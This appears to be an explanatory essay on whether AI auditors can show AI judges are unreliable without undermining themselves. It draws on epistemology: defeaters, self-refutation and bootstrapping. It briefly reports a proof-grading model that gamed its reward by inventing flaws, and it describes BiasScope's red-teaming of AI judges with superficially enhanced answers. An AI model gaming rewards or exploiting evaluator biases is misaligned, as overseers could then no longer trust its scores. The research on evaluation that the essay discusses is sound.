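# Can AI systems be used to show that AI evaluators are unreliable without undermining the argument?

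## What is the critique, and why might it undermine itself?

An AI judge is an AI model that scores, ranks or labels the output of other models. Most AI judges are large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind chatbots, so researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". AI judges have well-known faults. Many favour longer answers or whichever answer comes first, and some favour the work of models similar to themselves (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026, *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*). Some of the evidence for these faults comes from researchers using other AI models to check the judges' work.

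In this report, "the critique" means an argument, built on that kind of evidence, that an AI judge or AI judges in general are unreliable. It rests at least partly on the work of another AI system. The worry is that the critique undermines itself by relying on an AI evaluator to show that AI evaluators are unreliable. If nobody should trust AI evaluators, then nobody should trust the one the critique relies on.

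### What AI judges do

Judging takes two main forms. In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one answer and gives it a mark. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt for rating a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with the reasoning written out before the number. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes the pairwise judge as a function that takes an instruction and two responses and returns the name of one response. Random guessing would get half of these verdicts right, so 50% is the baseline for any pairwise error rate. In either form, the developer can supply a reference answer, which helps on factual questions that the judge may not be able to answer correctly.

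Researchers use AI judges mostly because of cost. Human evaluators are scarce and expensive, and older automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, often track human opinion poorly on complex or creative tasks. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) examined 3,334 research papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used an AI judge. In 2025, 46% used one and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% of that year's papers explicitly checked an AI judge against human judgments.

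Yang and colleagues' finding that researchers seldom check AI judges itself relies on AI readers, though people did check their work. Three language models read an initial pool of 14,171 papers, and a fourth corrected the results. Human readers then went through a sample of 110. On whether a paper used an AI judge, the models' final answer matched the human one 95% of the time, while two human readers matched each other 89% of the time.

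### Three kinds of auditor

From here on, "auditor" means an AI system used to find faults in an AI judge. Auditors work in quite different ways, which affects how much the critique depends on their reliability.

A "meta-judge" assesses an AI judge's evaluation, using that evaluation and everything the judge received. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the Chinese company DeepSeek built for mathematics. DeepSeek had first trained a model to grade proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, rewarding it for matching human experts' marks. But on a flawed proof, the grader could earn full reward by giving the right mark while inventing flaws. So experts rated a set of the grader's reports, and the company trained a second model on those ratings to check whether each reported flaw exists and justifies the mark. With this second model's feedback in the grader's training, the average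 quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The second model supplied those scores, so relying on them alone would mean trusting one AI evaluator to show that another had improved. Shao and colleagues also report that the system's automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, which is better evidence. The method has since spread. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) includes a similar prompt, used to generate training data, that directs a model to return to the original solution and check each alleged defect.

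*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) red-teamed AI judges, searching for inputs on which they fail. It started from pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and had a "teacher" model make the worse answer superficially more attractive, for example by making it longer, while changing its substance as little as possible. The teacher then examined the judge's mistakes and proposed new biases that might explain them. To test each proposed bias, the researchers rewrote the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a set of pairs with objective correctness labels, and counted how often the judge now chose them. The average error rate across seven fairly small judges rose by 6.9 percentage points. For one of them, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, it rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than chance. Any rise in the error rate was enough to confirm a bias, which is a low bar. Still, the researchers identified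 the judges' errors using JudgeBench's labels, without relying on the teacher's opinion of the judge.

Another approach uses automated investigators, which inspect the components of an evaluation for faults. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, gave an AI agent the files behind 168 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), including instructions, answer keys and grading code. The agent, which had to cite a file for every fault it reported, reported major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks. In the safety and retrieval benchmarks, most of the problems were in the grading, including unreliable AI judges. On one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, the agent independently found 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers had set out to fix. On seven other tasks that the researchers reviewed by hand, 8 of its 11 findings held up under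 a strict standard. That is a respectable record, but the 25.7% probably includes a fair number of false alarms.

Investigators of this type are cheap to run. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of auditing 50 complex bioinformatics tasks at under $15. The paper's system also found 12 faults in a science benchmark that had already passed several rounds of human review, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12.

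The vocabulary in this area is not settled. Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, has an "auditor" model that simulates scenarios for another model and a "judge" model that scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour. Petri's judge is an AI judge like any other, but its auditor falls outside the definition above because it examines how a model behaves and does not look for faults in a judge.

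### A thousand verdicts

Suppose a company has an AI judge compare 1,000 pairs of answers and give a verdict on each pair, either "A is better" or "B is better". The company then shows a second model each question, both answers and the verdict, and asks whether the verdict is right. The second model flags 170 verdicts as wrong. Nobody has yet checked any of the flags by hand.

Reporting that the judge errs 17% of the time assumes that all 170 flags are correct and that the auditor missed nothing. How far off the figure might be depends on how often the auditor raises false alarms and how often it overlooks real mistakes. If the company goes further and announces that AI evaluators are unreliable, it faces another problem, because its evidence came from an AI evaluator. An argument is self-undermining when accepting its conclusion removes the support for its premises, and the company's argument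 seems to do this.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that when models evaluate models, the justification is circular, and that this circularity "cannot be eliminated by improving the model or calibrating the evaluator". The examples above give some reason to doubt this, because DeepSeek's experts, the labels in JudgeBench and the benchmark authors who confirmed the 12 faults are all outside the supposed circle. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) makes the more modest claim that any audit has to include the AI judge itself, with its scores checked against answers of known quality.

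### Reliability, defeaters and higher-order evidence

To say anything more exact about the company's problem takes three ideas from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief.

Reliability is the simplest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes a reliable process as one that yields a high ratio of true beliefs to false ones. For an AI judge, reliability means the proportion of its verdicts that are correct on a stated kind of question. A single verdict has no reliability, because it is just right or wrong. The "stated kind of question" matters too, since a judge may do well on grammar and badly on geometry. So does the standard of correctness. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with the ratings of two groups of people. On average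 the judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with those of three experts and at 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since they agreed with one another quite well. They seem to have been rating something else. (Statisticians would call both panels "reliable", meaning consistent. A panel can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing, and the word does not have that sense here.)

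A defeater is evidence that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. Kelp illustrates the two standard types in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*. A rebutting defeater gives you reason to think your belief is false. For example, you believe that your favourite band is playing tonight, and then you hear that the show is off because a member has fallen ill. An undercutting defeater means that the grounds for your belief no longer support it. For example, you believe a surface is red because it looks red, and then someone tells you that a red light is shining on it. The surface may well be red, but it would look red even if it were white, so its appearance no longer gives you a reason to believe anything about its colour.

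The critique can supply either type. Suppose that in one of the 1,000 pairs, the judge preferred an answer that gives 17 times 24 as 398. The auditor can rebut that verdict by pointing out that the product is 408, which anyone can check by hand. Now suppose the auditor finds that the judge nearly always picks whichever answer comes first. Many of the verdicts will still be right, but the fact that the judge gave them is no longer a reason to think so.

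A defeater can itself be defeated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* retells an example in which you see Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother then reports that Tom was abroad that day and that his twin brother was at the library, which casts doubt on what you saw. You then learn that the mother is a compulsive liar and there is no twin, so your first belief is justified again. The company's flags are like the mother's report. They count against the judge until someone has reason to discount the auditor, and the critique's own conclusion might be that reason.

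Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well a thinker or source handles evidence, rather than about the question itself. *Higher Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010) gives fatigue, drugs and disagreement among competent people as everyday sources of it. The usual example is a pilot, who appears in Elga's *Lucky to Be Rational* and, as Aisha, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*. Aisha is flying a small unpressurised plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She studies the gauges and maps and correctly calculates that she does. Then she notices her altitude. She may well be short of oxygen, which impairs reasoning while leaving the pilot feeling clear-headed, and pilots who do this kind of calculation at that altitude get it right only half the time.

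The altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, yet most people feel that Aisha should become less confident of reaching Hawaii. Some philosophers disagree and hold that she should go on believing what the gauges in fact support. Someone who learns that a surface is lit by a red lamp can still see that, before they knew about the lamp, the red appearance was a fair reason to believe the surface was red. Aisha, however, has to doubt whether the readings ever supported her conclusion. The red light also gives reason to doubt only beliefs about colour, while thin air gives Aisha reason to doubt any delicate reasoning she attempts at that altitude.

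The company's staff are mostly in the position of a control tower hearing Aisha's fuel estimate over the radio. Knowing her altitude gives the tower a reason to discount the estimate, and staff there can redo the calculation if they have the same charts, because the thin air doesn't affect them. The auditor is also unaffected if the problem is specific to the judge. But if the problem affects AI evaluators in general, the auditor is like a co-pilot in the same cabin who reports that the pilot seems confused, and its own judgment may be impaired too.

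### Three possible conclusions

Which of those positions the auditor occupies depends on which of three claims the critique is meant to prove. People who write about AI judges do not always distinguish these claims.

The narrowest conclusion is that the judge was wrong to prefer the answer containing 398. This implies nothing about the auditor or the judge's other 999 verdicts. At this scope, the critique depends only on the auditor being right about this one pair.

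A wider conclusion is that this judge is unreliable on this task. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) argues for a similar conclusion about several judges. Its task is to mark a student's mathematical solution against a reference answer and a rubric, which requires spotting missing steps and giving partial credit. It finds that leading models struggle when the reasoning comes from real people. Such a result may also cast doubt on the auditor, but only if the auditor is the same model or a close relative, or if auditing requires the skill the judge lacks. Checking whether a reported flaw exists differs from marking a proof from scratch, and Shao and colleagues think it is easier.

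The widest of the three conclusions is that AI evaluators are unreliable in general. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) questions the assumption that language models are capable evaluators, partly because they often conflate distinct qualities such as fluency and relevance. Only this conclusion necessarily covers the auditor, whatever its design. A critic who shows that one judge marks geometry badly, but concludes that "AI cannot evaluate AI", therefore casts doubt on the auditor too, which the original finding did not do. The first condition for a sound critique is that its conclusion names the judge, the task and the standard of correctness. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether it covers the auditor.

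## When does an argument against a way of judging defeat itself?

A critic who uses an auditor against AI judges can expect an objection that runs like this:

1. The critique concludes that AI evaluators are unreliable.
2. Its evidence consists of verdicts from AI evaluators.
3. The verdicts of an unreliable source support nothing.
4. So anyone who accepts the critique's conclusion loses the evidence for it.

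The fourth claim follows from the other three, so the objection works against any critique for which those three are true, but each of the three can be false.

If the company with the 1,000 verdicts concludes only that its judge grades geometry badly, the first claim is false, because that conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to the auditor.

The second claim is false when the evidence is something other than a verdict, such as a calculation that staff can redo themselves or, in BiasScope, the labels in JudgeBench.

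The third claim equates "unreliable" with "uninformative". Suppose a smoke alarm goes off ten times a year, nine times because of toast and once because of a fire. Only 10% of its alarms are correct, but anyone who hears it at night should still get out of bed, because a fire is far more likely when the alarm is sounding than when it is quiet. Similarly, an AI judge that picks the better of two answers 65% of the time is too inaccurate to settle a close contest, but it does better than chance. A source's verdicts provide no evidence only if the probability of each verdict is the same whatever the facts are. Otherwise, the strength of the evidence depends on those probabilities, including when the source is used as evidence of its own unreliability.

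So the objection applies fully only if the company claims that AI evaluators in general do no better than chance, and its only evidence is its auditor's unchecked flags. The company's own claim would then imply that those 170 flags are no more reliable than coin tosses.

### Contradictions, awkward assertions and unsupported conclusions

People use "self-defeating" for several different faults, and it matters which one the critique has.

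Some statements contradict themselves. Castagnoli's *«Everything Is True», «Everything Is False»*, a study of ancient self-refutation arguments, gives the example "This triangle has four sides", which is false whoever says it. The verdict "Every verdict by an AI evaluator is wrong" has a similar problem when an AI evaluator gives it, because if it were correct, it would also be wrong. If every other AI verdict were wrong, this one couldn't be false either, since its being false would make it true. This is the ancient Liar paradox. But "AI evaluators are unreliable" is a weaker claim. Unreliable evaluators are sometimes right, so an AI evaluator could make this claim and be correct.

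Other statements are consistent in themselves but clash with the act of making them. The standard example is shouting "I'm not shouting". Drawing on J. L. Mackie's classification, Brandon (1982) explains in *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth* that the person may well have something true to convey and only needs another way to convey it. Sometimes there is no other way. Descartes could never coherently assert "I am not thinking", although, as Brandon remarks, it is certainly true of him now that he is dead. A chatbot that writes "I cannot write English" makes the same mistake as the person shouting. The company avoids this mistake because people can publish a report on the unreliability of AI evaluators without relying on an AI evaluator to publish it.

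The critique risks undermining the support for its own premises. Machuca, in *Global Evolutionary Arguments*, calls arguments that do this "epistemically self-refuting", a term from the epistemologist Richard Fumerton. Dixon (2022), in *The insignificance of philosophical skepticism*, uses a slightly wider definition, on which an argument defeats itself if any of its premises, its conclusion or its reasoning defeats itself or any of the others.

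A self-defeating argument can still have a true conclusion. Suppose someone believes that dreams don't predict the future because a voice in a dream said so. The belief is true, but the dream gives no reason to hold it, and anyone who accepts what the voice said can no longer cite the voice as evidence.

Dixon's own argument is against the sceptic who says that you don't know you have hands, because you can't rule out being a brain in a vat that receives a simulation of the world. Dixon replies that the same standard blocks knowledge of the sceptic's conclusion, since nobody can rule out that the senses are reliable and that people do know they have hands. If the sceptic insists that the argument can give us knowledge of its conclusion, the sceptic has to say that we both know and don't know that conclusion. If the sceptic gives up that claim, the argument is "idle", meaning that it supports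 nothing. If Dixon is right, the sceptic's argument fails, but this doesn't prove that anyone has hands.

A vendor who shows that the company's argument defeats itself has only removed one argument against the vendor's judge. The judge may still be wrong 17% of the time, or 40%, and the vendor needs separate evidence to show otherwise.

### Protagoras and the infallible evaluator

The Greek thinker Protagoras taught that man is the measure of all things, meaning that things are for each person as they seem to that person. Later writers often simplified this to "every appearance is true". Sextus Empiricus credits Democritus and Plato with the reply that it appears to some people that not every appearance is true. If every appearance is true, then that one is too, so not every appearance is true.

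Castagnoli points out that the doctrine refutes itself only given the further fact that somebody disagrees with Protagoras, as an opponent in a debate would. Castagnoli also argues that such ancient arguments mostly aimed to silence an opponent, and that forcing someone to give up a claim is different from proving it false. In Plato's *Euthydemus*, for instance, the sophist Dionysodorus says nobody can make a mistake, and then criticises something Socrates has said. Socrates asks whether it was a mistake. If it wasn't, the criticism has no point, and if it was, mistakes are possible. Dionysodorus has lost the debate, but a stubborn enough defender of his claim could say that debating is a silly game whose rules have no bearing on what the world is like.

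The real Protagoras could also answer the charge of self-refutation, because the original doctrine says that things are true *for* someone. He can agree that the doctrine is false for those who reject it and still hold that it is true for him. This reply isn't available for the simplified version because, as Castagnoli notes, once somebody rejects it, not every appearance can be true.

An argument of the same form refutes the view that AI evaluators are infallible. Suppose that every verdict by every AI evaluator is correct. One of these evaluators reviews a batch of AI verdicts and reports that some are wrong. That report must then be correct, so some AI verdicts are wrong. This contradicts the supposition, so the supposition is false.

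The critic who argues this way needs only the fact that the dissenting evaluator gave that verdict, which anyone can confirm by reading the log. The opponent, who thinks all the verdicts are correct, supplies the assumption that this one is. The objection from self-defeat therefore fails, because the critic never used the evaluator's accuracy as a premise.

The argument proves that at least one AI verdict is wrong, but not which one, and it is consistent with an error rate of one in a million. Hardly anyone believes that AI evaluators are infallible. A vendor who claims 95% accuracy can agree that some verdicts are wrong, and if an auditor reports that the judge is right only half the time, the vendor can say that this report is one of the 5% of verdicts that are wrong.

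A critic can accomplish more with the method by using it against a policy. Suppose the vendor tells customers to act on its model's verdicts without checking them. A customer has the model review 1,000 of its own earlier verdicts, and it rejects 60. Under the vendor's policy, the customer must now act on both those 60 verdicts and their rejections. Nobody can do both, so the vendor has to change the policy, although nobody yet knows whether the verdicts or the rejections were mistaken.

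### Doubts that cover everything

The ancient sceptics tried to describe their outlook without asserting anything about how things are, but critics have accused them of refuting and contradicting themselves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* records. Sextus, the best known of them, compared sceptical arguments to a ladder, according to the encyclopedia's article *Sextus Empiricus*. A man can climb a ladder to a high place and then kick it down, and a sceptic can likewise use arguments to reach a position and then demolish those arguments too. The sceptic hopes that reaching this position will bring peace of mind.

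The ladder image suits someone who wants to reach a certain state of mind rather than prove a thesis. A manager could read the auditor's 170 flags, lose faith in every AI evaluator, including the auditor, and then discard the flags. The manager's habits might be better for it, but the manager could no longer report that the judge errs 17% of the time or give a sceptical colleague a reason to do the same, because the flags were the only evidence.

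A modern argument from evolution has the same difficulty. As Machuca presents it, natural selection shaped the processes by which we form beliefs, but it favours survival and reproduction, which false beliefs can serve as well as true ones. The conclusion is that we have no justification for believing that these processes are reliable. The usual reply is to deny that false beliefs are as useful as true ones. Another objection is that the argument defeats itself, because people arrived at the theory of evolution, and at the inference from it, by using the same faculties whose reliability is in doubt.

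According to Machuca, the problem is that the argument applies to every belief, including the ones it starts from. Other evolutionary arguments are more limited. Some question only our beliefs about objective moral facts, so a person who accepts them can still trust biology.

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued that people who accept both evolution and metaphysical naturalism (roughly, the view that there is no God or anything like God) have reason to doubt all their beliefs, including those two. The self-defeat is supposed to be a problem only for his opponents, because Plantinga accepts evolution but not naturalism. He also noticed that someone who doubts everything should doubt the reason for doubting, which seems to restore the original beliefs and start the process again.

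Defenders of our faculties can reverse the argument. If true beliefs help creatures survive, evolution has probably given us reliable faculties. But the defenders rely on those same faculties to reach this conclusion, so their argument is circular. Some philosophers think such circularity can be harmless. Machuca is unconvinced and concludes that, since the argument against our faculties defeats itself and the argument for them is circular, a reasonable person might suspend judgement.

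The same symmetry holds for AI judges. A vendor who objects to the company's use of an AI auditor can't very well answer by having another AI evaluator certify the judge. But Machuca's stalemate does not apply here. A person who doubts all human faculties has nothing left to check them with, whereas a company that doubts AI evaluators can still check them with its staff, calculators and test programs.

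*Meta-Philosophical Skepticism, Self-Defeat and Pragmatic Justification* (Liu, 2025) presents an argument that applies this kind of doubt to philosophy itself. The first premise is that equally able and well-informed philosophers disagree about nearly everything in their subject. The second is that when such people disagree so widely, they should suspend judgement about philosophical claims. But the second premise is a philosophical claim about which able philosophers disagree, so anyone who accepts the argument should also suspend judgement about that premise.

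Liu reviews several attempts to save the argument. Brennan suggests that philosophical methods may happen to work on the small set of questions the sceptic needs answered. Liu finds this ad hoc, because explaining why they work only there would require more philosophy of the disputed kind. Ballantyne suggests that the argument might only slightly reduce confidence in its own premises. Liu replies that philosophers could then say the same about their other beliefs.

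Both suggestions are more promising for AI evaluators than for philosophy, because evaluators can be tested on questions with known answers, while philosophers have no agreed list of correct answers. If the company tested its auditor on pairs with known answers and found that 92% of its flags were correct in arithmetic and 60% in geometry, it could explain why it trusts the auditor's arithmetic flags more than its geometry flags.

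The sceptic can also argue from the opponent's own premises, the tactic that worked against the infallible evaluator. Machuca's sceptic does this, using the evolutionary argument only to see what other people's commitments imply. Liu objects that opponents who discover what their premises imply can simply drop them. That is a fair objection to scepticism about philosophy, because the sceptic wanted to establish something and can't do so once the premises are dropped. It is a weaker objection to the customer who tested the vendor's policy, because the customer's aim was to get the vendor to drop the premise that customers can safely act on unchecked verdicts.

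Liu's own solution is to let sceptics keep using premises that the evidence no longer supports, so long as holding them serves some general practical interest. A hospital might similarly stop using an AI judge after a worrying audit that nobody had been able to verify. This could be justified as a precaution, but the hospital would know no more than before about how often the judge was wrong.

### How to attack one way of judging and keep the rest

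The simplest defence against self-defeat is to make an exception for oneself. Aristotle considered this move on behalf of someone who says that everything is false except this very statement. Castagnoli explains that this one exception leads to endless others, because if the statement is true, then it is also true that the statement is true, and so on. Liu cites Elga's defence of such an exception, which holds that a fundamental rule for forming beliefs must be dogmatic about its own correctness to be consistent. Even if that is right, an AI auditor is not a fundamental rule. A company that calls every AI evaluator unreliable except its own auditor has to explain what is special about the auditor, and whatever makes that model good probably makes some others good too.

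In 2007 the philosopher Jonathan Weinberg tried a more principled approach. His target was philosophers' use of intuitions as evidence. An intuition here is an immediate judgement about an imagined case, such as whether a character in a story knows something or only believes it. Surveys had suggested that these judgements vary with things that shouldn't matter. *On doing better, experimental-style* (Weinberg 2009) gives examples that anyone who has worked with AI judges will recognise. The order of the cases and small differences in wording can both change people's answers. In one experiment, people made more severe moral judgements at a dirty desk than at a tidy one.

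The experimenters could not reject intuitions just for being fallible, because perception is fallible too and they relied on it to read their results. Weinberg therefore asked whether people can catch the mistakes. *A New Hope for Philosophers’ Appeal to Intuition* (Szmuc, 2012) quotes the definition that a fallible source is "hopeful" to the extent that we can detect and correct its errors, and "hopeless" if our practices lack this ability. Weinberg's principle is that nobody should trust a hopeless source.

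Szmuc lists four things that can give people hope of catching a source's mistakes: other sources confirm its results, its results fit together, people know the conditions in which it tends to fail, and people have some idea of how it works. Eyesight does well on all four. How well an AI judge does depends on the task. If it marks arithmetic, a calculator can confirm its verdicts, and staff can soon learn which problems it tends to get wrong. If it ranks short stories, it is much less clear what would count as catching a mistake.

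Seeger's *The Critique from Experimental Philosophy* points out two constraints that Weinberg placed on the 2007 argument. The argument must not itself rest on hopeless intuitions, and its standard must not be so strict that ordinary and scientific sources of evidence also fail it. Weinberg therefore did not challenge logical and mathematical intuitions or the everyday application of concepts, only intuitions about "esoteric, unusual, far-fetched, or generally outlandish" cases.

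Some philosophers suspected that the argument would spread to other practices regardless. Timothy Williamson had compared scepticism about everyday judgement to "a bomb which, if it detonates properly, will blow up the bombers". Weinberg agrees that this happens to one kind of sceptic, who starts from the bare possibility of error and refuses to count anything as evidence unless both sides accept it. Such a sceptic can cast doubt on anything, including science. The experimenters instead start from measured errors in a particular practice and leave all other evidence available. They can then investigate whether another practice has the same problem, and it may well not.

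A bad result does not always mean giving up the practice, either. Weinberg's example is colour vision, which also varies with irrelevant factors. It is good enough to tell a red traffic light from a green one, but people may need a colour chart to read a litmus strip, and some measurements require an instrument instead. A company that finds that the order of the answers influences its judge has similar options. It can show that the effect is too small to matter for its purposes, change the procedure, or stop using the judge for that task.

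Seeger, however, thinks that Weinberg's restrictions do not hold. The objection, which is also relevant to criticism of AI judges, concerns the first source of hope, confirmation from outside. If this confirmation must be direct, as when touch confirms that there is a glass on the table, philosophical intuitions may well lack it. But so do the basic intuitions of logic that Weinberg needs, so the argument undermines itself. If indirect confirmation also counts, such as successful use in other fields, logic and mathematics pass easily because nearly every science uses them. But Weinberg hasn't shown that philosophical intuitions fail this test, so the argument doesn't count against them. Seeger gives examples of their successful use in law and evolutionary biology.

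Weinberg can answer part of this objection by saying that nobody has confirmed philosophical intuitions *so far*. Seeger allows that reply but points out that it weakens the attack. The rest of the objection shows that restricting the conclusion is not enough. The critic also needs a reason for distrusting one source that doesn't apply to the sources the critic depends on.

The company could easily make this mistake by rejecting its judge because no human has checked the judge's verdicts on these 1,000 pairs. No human has checked the auditor's flags on them either, so the same reason would rule out the auditor. The company could reasonably defend the auditor by citing its good results on similar pairs, but the judge may have good results on similar pairs too, so the company has to check the judge's results before calling it worse. It needs a difference between the two, such as a test with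 known answers that the auditor passed and the judge failed.

A second condition on a sound critique is that its evidence would still be reliable if its conclusion were true. A critic can test this by assuming the conclusion and asking, for each piece of evidence, why anyone should still rely on it. "AI evaluators are no better than chance, since our auditor flagged 170 verdicts" fails the test, because the auditor is itself an AI evaluator. "Our judge got at least 40 of these 1,000 pairs wrong, since our auditor flagged them and our staff confirmed each error by hand" passes, even if the auditor is a poor one, because the evidence rests on the staff's checks.

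## Can a source give evidence that it is itself unreliable?

The company could save the cost of an auditor by having the judge check its own 1,000 verdicts. Few people would be impressed if the judge approved all of them, but most would worry if it rejected half, even though the evidence would come from the same model. Philosophers have mostly discussed the first situation, in which a source gives itself a good report, usually with an example involving a car.

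### Roxanne's fuel gauge

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* retells the philosopher Jonathan Vogel's 2000 example of a driver called Roxanne. Her fuel gauge is reliable, but she has never checked whether it is. One day it reads "full", so she concludes that the tank is full. She then compares that conclusion with the reading and infers that the gauge was right. The next day it reads "¼", and she reasons in the same way. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013) discusses a version in which she does this for ten days, concludes that the gauge was right every time, and infers that it is reliable.

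Concluding that a source is reliable from a track record scored by that same source, as Roxanne does, is usually called bootstrapping. Vogel meant the example as an objection to reliabilism, which in its simplest form holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight, her gauge and generalising from many cases are all reliable, so simple reliabilism implies that she is justified in trusting the gauge by the end of the week, but hardly anyone thinks she is.

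The gauge would have earned a perfect score whatever it read, because Roxanne compares each reading with a belief about the tank that she got from that same reading. A gauge stuck at "full" would also have scored ten out of ten. Roxanne might detect a bad gauge from what she knows about cars, for instance if it still read "full" after 500 miles. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, rules this out by having Roxanne's brother drive the car or add fuel each day before she looks, so that she can't learn anything from the pattern of readings.

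The company would be doing what Roxanne did if it tested the judge with the judge's own verdicts as the answer key. This could happen by accident if one team had the judge label a set of pairs and another team later took those labels for correct answers. The judge would score close to 100%, which would show only that it tends to give the same verdict twice.

### Investigations that cannot lose

Titelbaum's diagnosis starts from an old idea, that an investigation can't support a conclusion if it could never have undermined it. Titelbaum calls an investigation of some claim "no-lose" if it meets three conditions before it begins:

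1. The investigator is not yet justified in believing the claim.
2. The investigator knows that, at the end, they will not be justified in believing that the claim is false.
3. The investigator knows that, if the claim is true, they will be justified in believing it at the end.

If bootstrapping worked, and Roxanne knew that it did, her week with the gauge would meet all three conditions for a no-lose investigation. Titelbaum concludes that bootstrapping doesn't work, because a correct theory of justification would not allow no-lose investigations.

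The conditions concern what the investigator knows in advance. Someone who drills where there is oil is bound to find it, but the drilling is still a fair test because the driller doesn't know how it will turn out.

Titelbaum illustrates the idea with a king who has heard a rumour that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. The rumour comes from an unreliable source, so the king orders Giacomo to entertain the court with tales of his conquests. If Giacomo is a ladies' man, the tales must be true. If he isn't, he must invent some that sound real. Disobedience means death, so the king knows he will hear convincing tales either way. The rumour is in fact correct, and every tale is true. It would still be absurd for the king to say at the end of the evening that he now had good reason to believe the rumour.

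Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis and doubted it. His counterexample was the process by which I come to believe that I am conscious, which could never lead me to believe that I'm not, yet seems perfectly good. Titelbaum replies that this case fails the first condition, because I never investigate whether I am conscious while lacking justification for believing that I am. Titelbaum does exempt a few odd cases, such as investigators who will forget some of their evidence.

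An AI vendor can easily end up in the king's position. Suppose the vendor has its judge explain why each of its verdicts is correct, then shows customers 1,000 convincing explanations. A fluent model can produce those whether or not the verdicts are right. A critic who tells an auditor to explain what is wrong with each verdict makes the same mistake in the other direction.

### Where does Roxanne go wrong?

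Barnett's diagnosis is simpler. Roxanne makes her mistake on the first day. Nobody is justified in believing what a source reports without some prior reason to think it reliable, so she was never justified in believing that the tank was full. On this view, checking a source against itself is just another case of trusting a source without a reason to.

Many philosophers reject this requirement, partly because people seem to rely on some sources, such as their own eyes, without verifying them first. These philosophers think Roxanne can reasonably believe that the tank is full but can't reasonably conclude that the gauge is reliable, so they have to find a faulty step in her reasoning from one to the other. Barnett examines three candidates for that step.

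The mistake might be in the step from "the tank is full" to "the gauge was right today". Similarly, if a surface that looks red is red, it isn't a white surface under a red light, but its appearance can't be your reason for ruling that out. Perhaps a reading can justify a belief about the fuel but not one about the gauge. Barnett allows that Roxanne may not be able to learn about the gauge this way. But if she believes both that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, she can hardly remain undecided about whether the reading is correct.

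The problem might instead lie in the step from each single day to all ten. Small risks of error add up, so a reader can believe each claim in a long book and still expect to find a mistake in it. Barnett answers that ten readings are too few for this to matter. A gauge that is right 99.9% of the time has a 99% chance of being right ten times in a row.

The remaining step is from ten correct readings to the conclusion that the gauge is reliable. A gauge that showed one of five possible readings at random would be right ten times in a row about once in ten million tries. So Barnett argues that if Roxanne is justified in believing that there were ten correct readings, it is hard to see how she could be justified in doubting the gauge.

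Jonathan Weisberg, one of the philosophers Barnett opposes, has a more general rule against such reasoning, called "No Feedback". Roughly, if someone draws beliefs from some data and then draws a further conclusion from those beliefs, the argument fails unless the data alone would have supported that conclusion strongly enough. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, derives this rule from the standard Bayesian account of learning. On that account, your confidence in a claim after seeing some evidence should equal the confidence you had in it beforehand on the supposition that you would see that evidence. On Sunday, before she starts, Roxanne can ask how much she would trust the gauge if it read "full", then "¼", and so on through the week. She would trust it no more than she already does, because a bad gauge could just as easily produce those readings. So when the week is over,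 she should trust it no more than she did on Sunday.

A few philosophers are more tolerant of bootstrapping. Titelbaum cites James Van Cleve's argument that any theory that rules it out will lead to scepticism. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, consider Weisberg's blanket ban unwarranted and think fairly modest restrictions would be enough. Melchior argues that every position has a problem. If people can learn from a source before they know anything about its reliability, they can learn too easily that it is reliable, but if they can't, they face an infinite regress. Anyone who accepts that people can learn from such a source, but denies that they can learn from it in this way that it is reliable, has to deny that people know what follows from the things they know.

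The company doesn't have to settle this dispute, because it can check its judge against other evidence. But it still needs to know how much weight to give a source it hasn't checked yet.

### How far to trust a source of unknown reliability

Having a reason to trust a source doesn't always prevent bootstrapping. Barnett, adapting an example of Weisberg's, describes Charles, who knows that his barometer is reliable but not whether it is perfect. Charles trusts it a little too much, treating every reading as certain for a hundred days, and concludes that it is perfect.

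Barnett proposes that the right amount of trust is the source's expected reliability (ER), which is the average of its possible reliabilities, each weighted by its probability:

ER = Σ Pr(Rel = n%) × n%

Here Pr(Rel = n%) is the probability that the source is right n% of the time, and Σ means we add up the results for every possible value of n. If Charles's barometer is equally likely to be 95% or 100% reliable, its expected reliability is 97.5%, so he should be 97.5% confident in each reading. If a source is equally likely to be perfect or a guesser that is right half the time, its expected reliability is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%.

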